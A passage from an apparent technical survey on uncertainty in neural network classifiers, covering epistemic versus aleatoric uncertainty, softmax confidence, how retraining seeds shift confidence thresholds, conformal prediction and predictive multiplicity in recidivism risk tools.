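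Mutual information is not a probability of error, so the shoe's 0.134 does not mean a 13% chance of a wrong label. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which applies the same split to two-class detectors, states that it does not read mutual information that way. The other term, average entropy, can also be misread. If a third of the runs are certain of each of three classes, the average entropy is zero, which formally means no ambiguity, but runs that contradict each other are poor evidence that an input is clear. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends reading such cases simply as high epistemic uncertainty.

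### "Low, high or anything in between"

Mukhoti and colleagues write that the softmax entropy for the same out-of-distribution input might be "low, high or anything in between" in different models trained on the same data.

Their clearest example uses five networks trained on points along a line, each labelled 0 or 1. Near −4 and 4, both labels occur, so the data are ambiguous and all five networks have high entropy. Between −2 and 2, outside the training distribution, the networks disagree, and their entropies range from low to high. Mutual information is high only in this gap, while the entropy of their average prediction is high in the gap and in the ambiguous regions.

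They also built an image dataset, Dirty-MNIST, by adding ambiguous digits to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on it correctly gave the ambiguous digits higher entropy than the clear ones. But when they tested it on pictures of clothing, the entropies overlapped with those of both kinds of digit, so entropy could not distinguish the clothing from the digits.

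The overlap compares images of many pieces of clothing, so it does not directly show that the entropy of one image changes from model to model. Mukhoti and colleagues give better evidence for that in an appendix. They used an ensemble's average scores and mutual information, with a standard probability distribution, to predict how much the entropy would vary between its members. On out-of-distribution images, the real variation was much larger than predicted. They acknowledge that the prediction rests on strong assumptions, but the error is in the direction that supports their claim.

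An ensemble's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs can imply failures by its members. In the table, the two images have equal total entropy, but the shoe's mutual information is 0.134 higher, so its average entropy is 0.134 lower. At least one run must therefore give the shoe an entropy at least 0.134 lower than the digit's. The two runs that score the shoe at 0.99 and 0.93 do this, and they are more confident about the shoe than about the digit. The other three are less confident. In general, if one input's mutual information is higher than another's by more than δ and their total entropies differ by at most ε, at least one run gives the first input an entropy lower by more than δ − ε.

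The theorem guarantees that some runs get the order wrong, but not how many, and it matters little unless the total entropies are close. If the digit were clear and scored 0.995 in every run, all five runs would correctly give the shoe the higher entropy. A test set with few ambiguous images can therefore make single-model confidence look better than it would on data with more of them.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can waste labelling effort in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time. With clean digits to choose from, a single network that picked images by softmax entropy reached 90% accuracy after 245 labels, while an ensemble of three that used mutual information needed 155. When the pool instead held 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, the single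 network picked ambiguous digits and never got above about 50% accuracy. A method that measured how unusual an image's internal features were reached 70% with 240 labels.

### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

Pearce and colleagues point out that a single softmax score detects unfamiliar images better than chance, so it must contain some information about epistemic uncertainty. AUC here is the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a random familiar one, and guessing gives 0.50. Softmax confidence typically reaches between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05.

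Pearce and colleagues explain this by two tendencies of trained networks. The first is in the last layer, which has one weight vector for each class. Training tends to give these vectors similar lengths and spread their directions evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. To test whether this matters, they trained small networks on three digits with the last layer frozen in various arrangements. All the arrangements gave about 99.5% accuracy, but only the networks with evenly spread or normally trained weights were good at detecting clothing.

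The second tendency is that a deep network acts as a filter. It learns to extract the features that distinguish its classes and to discard everything else. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in odd combinations. Pearce and colleagues combine the two tendencies in a simplified formula for n classes:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−s × (f + 1/(n − 1))))

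Here s is the strength of the features and f is how closely their combination matches a known class, from −1 to 1. With ten classes, strong features in a familiar combination (s = 10, f = 1) give a confidence of 0.9999, while weaker features in a less familiar combination (s = 5, f = 0.5) give 0.70. The filter was demonstrated by showing a digit network some 130 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence had recognisable traces of digits.

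This explanation also gives a reason to distrust toy figures. One-dimensional inputs have no features to extract, so the filter cannot form. The five networks in the one-dimensional example may therefore make softmax look worse than it is for photographs.

Pearce and colleagues then trained image networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar images. Softmax entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUC of 0.884. Estimating how densely the training images populate the last layer's feature space raised this to 0.926. They therefore attribute 0.042 of the shortfall from a perfect 1 to the softmax stage, and the remaining 0.074 to the network mapping familiar and unfamiliar images to the same features. No measure based only on those features can separate such images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet averaged 0.995, but on different and possibly easier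 datasets.

AUC varied more between training runs than accuracy did. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the published standard errors over five runs imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in AUC, on a scale of 100, and about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

The two papers appeared at about the same time, and each discusses the other. Pearce and colleagues note that Mukhoti and colleagues focus on data with high aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Pearce's tests use standard datasets with little of it. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that feature density beat softmax in Pearce's experiments too. Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax captures epistemic uncertainty only partly. Their tests covered unrelated image collections, but not calibration or images altered to fool a network.

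Their findings also conflict less than they seem to. Pearce and colleagues show that confidence is informative on average, while Mukhoti and colleagues show that it can be unreliable for a particular input. An AUC of 0.884 means that softmax entropy puts about one pair in nine in the wrong order, and those pairs can change from run to run while the AUC stays nearly the same, as patients changed places in the X-ray study.

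### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The sceptical view is still common. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, show two photographs that one network classifies with nearly identical confidence, 1.0 and 0.998. It classifies the first correctly, but for the second it ranks the true class 27th. They add that temperature scaling does not address epistemic uncertainty. In support, they reproduce a long list of published criticisms of softmax, many of which Pearce and colleagues had collected in order to dispute them.

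Akhavan Attar and colleagues propose using the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

negative energy = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

This is 32.5 for the first photograph and 14.1 for the second. This pair shows that logits can contain extra information, but because it was chosen, it does not show how often that information helps. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 detected pictures of house numbers with an AUC of 0.946 using energy and 0.944 using softmax entropy. On CIFAR-100 images, energy did slightly worse than softmax entropy. Energy also has the theoretical weakness that training does not directly determine it, because adding the same number to every logit of an input changes the energy but not the cross-entropy loss.

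Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on the same tasks and found that a single score's usefulness depends on the task. On ImageNet, a single network was highly competitive at identifying its own likely mistakes. Deep ensembles, which average the scores of several runs, clearly beat it at detecting images very different from ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures.

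Smaller comparisons mostly agree. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained an ensemble of five models on intensive-care records and tested whether it could recognise newborns as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.701 using confidence and 0.752 using mutual information, but these results come from a single ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found mutual information the most reliable of three measures of epistemic uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar data, but warns that the ranking may depend on how those data differ from the training data.

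Both approaches fail on some unfamiliar images. ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside the ImageNet classes, chosen because they fool classifiers. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on it, softmax entropy from a single network had an AUC of 0.507, close to guessing, and mutual information from three networks reached only 0.555.

The newest results on active learning are less favourable to mutual information than the experiment with ambiguous digits. On two collections of tabular data, Hofman and colleagues found that no method beat labelling the examples where a single network's top two scores were closest. Total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty alone. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better than the single network, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems to matter most when the unlabelled data contain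 a great many ambiguous examples, and the earlier experiment's ratio of 60 to 1 was extreme.

### Is spread across seeds a measure of epistemic uncertainty?

Good results at detecting unfamiliar images do not prove that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. A more direct test is whether it falls as the training set grows. Jain and Bates prove that it should fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if the model has the right form and the calculation counts every possible setting of the weights according to how well it explains the data. Neural networks do not meet these conditions, but Mukhoti and colleagues' ensembles of five came close to the 1/n rate on CIFAR-10.

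| Share of CIFAR-10 used for training | Mutual information of five networks | Softmax entropy of one network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.457 | 0.319 |
| 20% | 0.225 | 0.231 |
| 100% | 0.048 | 0.275 |

Ten times as much data reduced the mutual information by a factor of 9.5, while the entropy of a single network showed no clear trend. On Dirty-MNIST, the mutual information fell much less, from 0.048 with 1% of the data to 0.029 with 10%. The spread across seeds therefore shrinks as data is added, but not at a dependable rate.

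A small spread can also be misleading, because all the runs can be overconfident on the same inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and stayed confident far from all the data. They attribute this to the task being so simple that every network generalises in the same way.

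Similar failures occur on more realistic data. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks for data about connected objects had different weights in each run but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed on shifted data where their errors grew. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an ensemble that predicts a quantity from distance. Outside the training range, every member's predictions continued in a straight line in the same direction, so the members agreed on badly wrong answers. Runs that differ only in their seed share any assumption built into the architecture, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

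An error that several networks share can even be mistaken for ambiguity in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten networks to predict a number and the amount of noise around it. In one region the true curve was complicated and almost free of noise. The networks all missed its shape in a similar way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low and the networks' errors were included in the noise estimate.

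Classifiers can also agree across runs on a wrong probability. In the hospital example from the previous section, suppose every run gives group A a recovery score of 0.825, although 90% of its patients recover. The mutual information is zero because the runs agree. The average entropy is 0.464, while the entropy of the true recovery rate is 0.325. The difference of 0.139 is counted as aleatoric uncertainty, even though a model that could separate group A from group B would remove it.

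Seeds also leave out the effect of having drawn one training set and not another. Jiménez and colleagues express this with a standard identity:

total variance = average variance between seeds + variance between training sets of the seed-averaged score

Suppose two seeds give a patient scores of 0.6 and 0.7 with one training set, and 0.8 and 0.9 with another. The variance between seeds is 0.0025 for each training set. The averages, 0.65 and 0.85, have a variance of 0.01, so the total variance is 0.0125. A developer with only one of the training sets can observe only a fifth of that total, however many seeds they try.

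Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets from a known formula and trained ten networks on each. An ensemble trained on a single set underestimated the total variance because it left out the variation between training sets. How much this matters depends on the task, as the conflicting measurements of seed and data effects showed.

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. This advice is sensible when runs agree, but when they disagree, it depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. Jiménez and colleagues count all variation between seeds as epistemic, because a different training procedure could reduce it. Some of that variation does not qualify under a narrower definition, which includes only uncertainty that more data would reduce. For example, training Miller and Blume's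 logistic regression to its single minimum would have removed its variation between seeds without data from any new patients.

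## What happens to a confidence threshold when the model is retrained

Many systems use a softmax score only to check whether it reaches a threshold. Retraining can move an input's score across that threshold even if the predicted label stays the same, so the system treats the input differently.

### Uses of a threshold

A photo service might file pictures automatically when the model's confidence is at least 0.90 and leave the rest for the owner to sort. A hospital might send low-confidence scans to a radiologist, which *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes as deferring ambiguous cases to human experts. Other systems reject inputs that look too different from their training data. A threshold can also save computing time by letting the system stop working on an input once its confidence is high enough.

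Most of these are forms of selective prediction. In the standard version, set out in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), a classifier abstains if its confidence is below the threshold and gives its label otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it labels. If a model labels 700 of 1,000 photographs and gets 35 wrong, its coverage is 70% and its error rate on those 700 is 5%. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it usually lowers the error rate on the inputs the model still labels.

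Developers can choose the threshold by trying several on labelled held-out data until they get the accuracy or coverage they want, as *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) describes. They can also work it out from costs. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, does this for a classifier that looks for attacks in network traffic. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected cost of raising the alarm is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of staying silent is pM. The alarm is therefore worthwhile when

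p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. This calculation holds only if the scores are close to the true probabilities.

### How often two runs disagree

Take one input, and let q be the share of runs that put it above the threshold. Jiang and colleagues' formula for how often two runs give different labels also works here, with passing and failing the threshold in place of the two labels:

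flip rate = 2q(1 − q)

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) lists this quantity as a standard measure of predictive multiplicity, but the two models being compared come from the Rashomon set and not necessarily from retraining.

The eDFR estimates this flip rate from a limited number of runs. It equals 2q(1 − q) multiplied by B/(B − 1), where B is the number of runs, because it only compares different runs. For the five cat scores and a threshold of 0.80, 2q(1 − q) is 0.48, and multiplying by 5/4 gives the eDFR of 0.60. With 100 runs, the correction is only 1%.

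Retraining can often change whether an input passes a confidence threshold, even when it almost never changes the input's label. Suppose that across runs, the logit difference for one input follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean corresponds to a score of 0.92. The label changes only if the logit difference falls below zero, which is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, so 99.9% of runs give the same label. But a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, which is only 0.38 standard deviations below the mean. The input passes that threshold in about 65% of runs, so the decision whether to act differs in 46% of pairs of runs.

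| Threshold | Logit difference needed | Runs that pass | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 98.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 91.8% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 64.7% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 28.9% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The standard deviation of 0.8 is invented, and it is larger than the variation in Miller and Blume's simulated patients. In their seed-only results with 5,000 training cases, the central 95% of logit differences appeared to cover an interval roughly 0.4 to 1.1 wide, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the flip rate at a threshold of 0.90 would be 26%, and with 0.1 it would be below 1%.

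What matters is how many standard deviations separate the input's typical score from the threshold. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, use this ratio for detectors that reject unfamiliar inputs:

probability that the decision reverses ≈ Φ(−|score − threshold| / standard deviation)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the logits in the example, the formula gives a probability of 0.35 that a new run departs from the more common decision. The probability that two runs disagree is higher, at 46%, because either run can be the one that departs.

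Lee and Kang kept the network fixed instead of retraining it, and resampled the reference images that a detector uses to identify familiar inputs. For a given spread of images, the variation in the detector's score was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of reference images in the nearest class. One collection of skin images had between 80 and 4,693 images per class, so if the classes had equal spread, scores would vary about 7.7 times as much for the smallest class as for the largest.

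Lee and Kang often found that decisions about the strangest inputs were the most stable. For nine of the 11 detection scores they tested on two standard image collections, a higher score went with a more repeatable decision. They also point out that a detector can be perfectly stable and still be wrong with high confidence.

### Flip rates for patients

Miller and Blume measured flip rates as well as the spread of scores. In their simulation the decision threshold was about 0.53. These are the average eDFRs for the neural network with two hidden layers:

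| True risk | Only the seed changes, 500 cases | Only the seed changes, 5,000 cases | New training data, 500 cases | New training data, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.069 | 0.398 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.404 | 0.173 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.000 |

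For patients near the threshold, changing only the seed reversed the decision in 6% to 11% of pairs of runs, while new training data reversed it in 16% to 40%. Decisions changed less often farther from the threshold. For patients with a true risk of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.7, the share of decisions reversed was close to zero with 5,000 cases. With 500 cases, it was 2% to 4% when only the seed changed and 12% to 13% with new training data. The highest average for any model when only the seed changed was 0.134, for logistic regression trained on random batches.

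Training on ten times as much data did not reduce the seed-only flip rate near the threshold. For patients with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6, the ePIW fell from 0.136 to 0.095, but the eDFR rose from 0.083 to 0.111. This is likely because a network trained on more data gives scores closer to the true risks, so more of these patients' scores fall close to 0.53. The averages can also hide large differences between patients. An average flip rate of 0.11 could mean that the decision is as unpredictable as a coin toss for about one patient in five and never flips for the rest.

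The heart attack data are a good reason not to treat every wide spread as a problem. The relevant threshold was about 0.07, and much of the variation between neural networks was among patients with a much higher risk. A patient whose score ranges from 0.25 to 0.45 across runs is above the threshold in every run. Miller and Blume conclude that unstable scores do not necessarily mean unstable decisions, but add that such fluctuations can still undermine a doctor's confidence in the model.

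At such a low threshold, risk scores that vary little between runs can also produce many flips. Suppose a patient's logit difference averages −2.59, which corresponds to a risk of 0.07, and has a standard deviation of 0.3. About two-thirds of runs give a risk between 0.053 and 0.092. That range is only four percentage points wide, but the flip rate is 50%. A developer therefore cannot judge how stable the decisions are from the spread of the scores alone.

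### Keeping the old threshold

A developer who retrains a model must also decide what to do with its threshold. Suppose two runs give six photographs these confidences:

| Photograph | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| F | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.80, run 1 accepts A, B and C. If the developer keeps that threshold, run 2 accepts only A, and coverage falls from a half to a sixth. The error rate among accepted photographs can change too, because it is now calculated from A alone.

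*Adsorbate-Free Screening of Dissociative Water Adsorption on Nickel Nanoparticles* (2026) uses a network to decide which structural motifs in nickel nanoparticles to keep, with a threshold of 0.80. Five runs differed only in the seed. Precision, the share of kept motifs that were worth keeping, was fairly steady, with a mean of 0.953 and a standard deviation of 0.018. Recall, the share of motifs worth keeping that the network kept, varied more, with a mean of 0.710 and a standard deviation of 0.062.

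One run had a recall of 0.762 and another had 0.602. If precision and recall both describe the whole validation set, the first run kept about 32% more motifs than the second. Their AUCs were much closer, at 0.970 and 0.957 respectively. Since the second run also ranked the motifs slightly less well, changing its threshold might not have removed the whole difference between the runs.

Santillana's experiments show that a threshold can transfer badly between models trained on different data. Each experiment removed one type of attack from the training data and tested whether the model abstained on that type. With a threshold of 0.50, the model abstained on an average of 37.5% of these attacks in one collection of network traffic and almost none in another. Even with a threshold of 0.99, it abstained on an average of only 17.8% in the second collection, because it assigned nearly full confidence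 to most of the unseen attacks. Changing the seed is a much smaller change than switching datasets, but in both cases the effect of a threshold depends on how the model's scores are distributed.

If the threshold was calculated from the costs of mistakes, there is a good argument for keeping it, since a new seed does not change those costs. A developer who keeps it should recalibrate each run, for example by temperature scaling, to remove differences in overall confidence between runs.

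Recalibration can keep the acceptance rate and error rate stable across retraining runs even when individual decisions change. In the earlier hospital example, both models are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.80, each accepts half of the patients and has an error rate of 17.5% on those it accepts. But model 1 accepts groups A and B, while model 2 accepts groups A and C, so they make different decisions for groups B and C, which together are half of all patients.

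### Resetting the threshold to keep coverage

Sometimes the number of accepted cases matters more than the threshold itself, for example when a radiologist has time for only 50 extra scans a day. The developer can then use held-out data to choose a new threshold for each run. If a threshold of 0.75 gives run 2 a coverage of one half, run 2 accepts photographs A, C and D. That is still three of the six photographs, but D has replaced B.

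Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, studied this problem with medical records from Stanford. They imagined a care manager who could contact only a fixed number of high-risk patients each month. For each of four kinds of emergency hospital admission, they trained ten neural networks and ten logistic regressions, varying only the random choices within each set of ten. They compared the models' lists of the highest-risk patients.

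Lopez-Martinez and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two equally long lists share two-thirds of their patients, the index is 0.5. For every type of admission and every list length, the lists from neural networks overlapped less than those from logistic regression. They conclude that instability is less of a concern for long lists than for short ones, which matter most when resources are scarce. All the scores were calibrated with a method that preserves their order except for ties, so calibration could not have made the lists agree.

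They publish the overlaps only as a plot, but they report how well the complete rankings agreed. For diabetes admissions, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.59 between neural networks and 0.91 between logistic regressions. Ignoring ties, two neural networks ordered about 21% of pairs of cases differently, compared with 5% for two logistic regressions. Diabetes is an extreme case, with only 701 positive examples among about five million. For emergency admissions of all kinds, two neural networks ordered only about 3% of pairs differently.

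Lopez-Martinez and colleagues say that overall performance was stable, but this is hard to judge from the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure useful for rare outcomes. Its standard deviation was below 0.01 in every case, but so was the area itself for three of the eight combinations of model and task.

A threshold can also hold an error rate steady while the selected examples change. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) studies an attack that tries to identify which examples were in a model's training data. The attack flags examples that pass a threshold chosen to give a target false positive rate. When only the seed changed, about half of the examples flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both (a Jaccard index of about 50%). Across 12 runs, the index fell below 7.6%, partly because each added run can only shrink the group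 flagged every time and enlarge the group flagged at least once. The overlap between two runs is easier to interpret, and it implies that a privacy audit based on one run would miss many examples that another run would flag. The attack uses a score derived from the model's confidence, so the result does not directly apply to ordinary softmax thresholds.

New training data can change a shortlist even more. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, compared lists of the ten most promising candidates from models trained on different random samples of the same chemistry data. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, equivalent to between fewer than one and about seven shared candidates. Their runs differed in both data and seed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed.

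Resetting a threshold to reach a target coverage does not guarantee a stable error rate. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) therefore fits thresholds separately for each training seed, freezes them before the final test, and counts the seeds that meet limits on both risk and coverage. This count is more informative than average risk and average coverage, because there may be no single run that achieves both averages.

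### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible classes instead of a single label. A clear photograph might get the set {cat}, and an unclear one {cat, dog}. The method guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true class. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true class "coverage", but the term has a different meaning in selective prediction.

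The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable rate of missed classes, α, such as 0.1.
2. Take n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. For each one, calculate 1 minus the softmax score of the true class.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every class for which 1 minus the softmax score is no greater than the threshold.

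With 99 held-out examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out examples, then

P(the set contains the true class) ≥ 1 − α

The proof applies to any fixed model, even one whose scores are inaccurate. The guarantee therefore holds for each training run that the developer calibrates in this way.

The conformal coverage guarantee is an average over inputs and over possible sets of held-out examples. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) uses a known result about how the true coverage varies around that average. If the threshold is the kth value in the sorted list of n held-out scores, coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With α = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 examples and 0.9 points for 999.

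The hospital example shows why the same guarantee can produce different sets for the same person. With a very large held-out dataset and α = 0.1, both models get a threshold of 0.675. A patient with a recovery score of 0.825 gets the set {recovers}, because the value for not recovering, 0.825, is above the threshold. A patient with a score of 0.675 gets a set containing both outcomes, because 0.675 is not above the threshold.

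| Group | Set from model 1 | Set from model 2 | Coverage with model 1 | Coverage with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | recovers | recovers | 90% | 90% |
| B | recovers | both outcomes | 75% | 100% |
| C | both outcomes | recovers | 100% | 75% |
| D | both outcomes | both outcomes | 100% | 100% |

Average coverage is 91.25% for both models, so both meet the guarantee. But for patients in group B, model 1 gives a single label, which is wrong for a quarter of them, while model 2 gives a set containing both classes. With only two classes, giving both is much the same as abstaining, so decisions still depend on the training run even with conformal prediction.

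With more classes, prediction sets with the same coverage can also differ in size. Akhavan Attar and colleagues built conformal sets for CIFAR-100 images with and without their adjustment for the overall size of the logits. With one standard method, coverage was 95% either way, but the average set contained 6.2 classes with the adjustment and 8.2 without it. They varied the adjustment in this comparison, not the seed. They argue that conformal sets inherit the weaknesses of the softmax scores used to build them.

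The sets can change even if nobody retrains the model. Papamichalis and colleagues calibrated fixed language models on independent samples of held-out data and compared the resulting sets of possible next tokens. The sets differed in 45% of contexts for Llama-3.2-1B and 76% for GPT-2. These models choose among at least 50,000 tokens, and a single added or removed token counts as a difference, so the sets may still have overlapped heavily. To isolate the effect of retraining, a researcher would need to calibrate every run on the same examples.

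Papamichalis and colleagues also show that choosing between calibrations can break the coverage guarantee. If someone calibrates a model on 20 independent samples of 999 examples each and deploys the version with the lowest coverage, expected coverage drops from 90% to about 88%. Someone might choose that version because lower coverage usually means smaller sets, which look more useful. Training several seeds and keeping the one with the smallest sets on the calibration data carries a similar risk. Papamichalis and colleagues propose rounding the threshold up to a shared grid so that different calibrations usually give the same threshold. This works for a fixed model, but it cannot make two training runs give the same scores.

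### Stopping early

Tests of a fixed threshold across several seeds are still rare, and most report how many inputs passed or how many errors occurred, not which inputs they were. A recent test of early stopping, *SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026), has this limitation. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, was trained to solve mathematics problems and assess its own answers. After each attempt, the model gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise the model tries again, up to ten attempts in total. The model writes this confidence as part of its answer, so it is not a softmax score, but the threshold works in the same way.

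Chen and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, with these average results over seven sets of problems:

| Seed | Stopped early | Stopped early with a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 86.3% | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| 43 | 85.1% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| 44 | 85.1% | 32.0% | 55.5% |

The share of all problems on which the system stopped early had a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points across three runs, while the share on which it stopped with a wrong answer had a standard deviation of 1.39 points. A developer who monitored only how often the system stopped would therefore have missed some of the variation in its mistakes. Three runs are too few to estimate either standard deviation precisely.

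Chen and colleagues also say that the seed affects which problems the model wrongly stops on more than it affects the overall rate of stopping. That is plausible, but they publish only rates, so two runs that each wrongly stop on about 31% of problems could be failing on nearly the same problems or completely different ones.

A threshold may also suit one run better than another. Chen and colleagues tried ten thresholds on the model from seed 42. Accuracy was 56.3% at 0.85, compared with 53.9% at 0.80 and 51.9% at 0.90. More than half of the drop between 0.85 and 0.90 came from a set of 30 competition problems, on which accuracy fell from 20% to 3%. With so few problems, the advantage of 0.85 could be partly luck. The other two seeds were still more accurate at 0.85 than seed 42 was at any other threshold, which suggests that 0.85 works well for more than seed 42. But Chen and colleagues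 did not try other thresholds on those two seeds, so a different one might have suited them better.

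## Whether the variation matters for the decisions people make

It seems unfair for a random seed to decide whether a patient gets a treatment or a prisoner gets parole. As an argument, the complaint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Equally good runs give the same person different scores.
2. Nothing about the person or the task favours one of these runs over the others.
3. The decision depends on the score.
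4. The decision therefore depends on an arbitrary choice.

Each premise holds better in some settings than in others. Even where all three are true, showing that the arbitrary choice harms or wrongs someone takes a further argument.

### How often equally good models disagree about a person

Retraining experiments leave little doubt that equally good runs can give the same person different scores. It is less certain how often the difference would change a decision. A study of a system in daily use found much less disagreement between models than is theoretically possible.

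*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend and return to prison. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build scoring rules that add up whole-number points for features such as level of education. They kept 78 rules with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

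Two rules picked at random gave the same label to a random person 91% of the time. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 rules gave the same label. The points assigned to the same feature varied widely from rule to rule, so the rules were not near-copies of each other.

Singh and Castillo also prove how low the agreement could have been. For K models with an average error rate of L, and leaving out a small rounding term,

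minimum agreement ≈ 1 − 2L(1 − L) × K/(K − 1)

For a given error rate, agreement is lowest when each person is misclassified by the same share of the models. Singh and Castillo began their search with rules that misclassified 35% of the people in the test set. For 78 models with that error rate, the minimum agreement is 54%, far below the 91% they observed.

The 78 rules disagreed about only 9% of people, so if they had a similar error rate, they must have made most of their mistakes on the same people. Their high agreement is therefore not evidence that they were right.

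All of the disagreement was among the remaining 30% or so of people, so two rules gave them different labels about 30% of the time on average. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold.

These results may not carry over to neural networks. Singh and Castillo compared labels, not scores. They started a search from ten seeds and then looked for fairer rules with similar accuracy, instead of using ordinary training runs. They also required that a worse record never lower a person's score, which left the rules less room to disagree.

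Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) found more conflict in another study of reoffending, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They trained 500 decision trees on COMPAS, a much-studied set of records of US defendants, and about 48% of people got a conflicting label from at least one tree. This measure counts a person even if the other 499 trees agree, so it exaggerates the difference from the Catalan result.

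Any such figure also depends on which models count as equally good. Singh and Castillo's main pool allowed error rates up to one percentage point above the starting rule's. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten points less accurate than the best. Many developers would never deploy a model that much worse, so its disagreement with the best one is weak evidence of how arbitrary the choice between good models is.

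### Reasons to prefer one run

Deploying the run with the highest accuracy on held-out data would gain a developer little on ordinary test data. Jordan found that the runs that scored best were hardly better than average on new images, so their lead was mostly luck.

More data can provide a better reason to choose one run over another. Roth and colleagues' procedure uses new outcomes to find which of two models is wrong about a group on which they disagree. The claim that nothing favours one run is therefore true only given the evidence available at deployment.

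The law can also supply a reason. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 rules produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the test set, this policy compared with the average starting rule as follows:

| | Starting rules | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly labelled as reoffenders, among those who did not reoffend | 43.0% | 27.8% |
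| Missed, among those who did reoffend | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Average of the accuracies for the two groups | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The last row shows that the policy was hardly better at telling the two groups apart. It gained accuracy mainly by labelling more people low-risk in a population where 71% did not reoffend. By these figures, the policy does less total harm only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety, but argue that the institution, not the inmate, should bear the consequences of the doubt.

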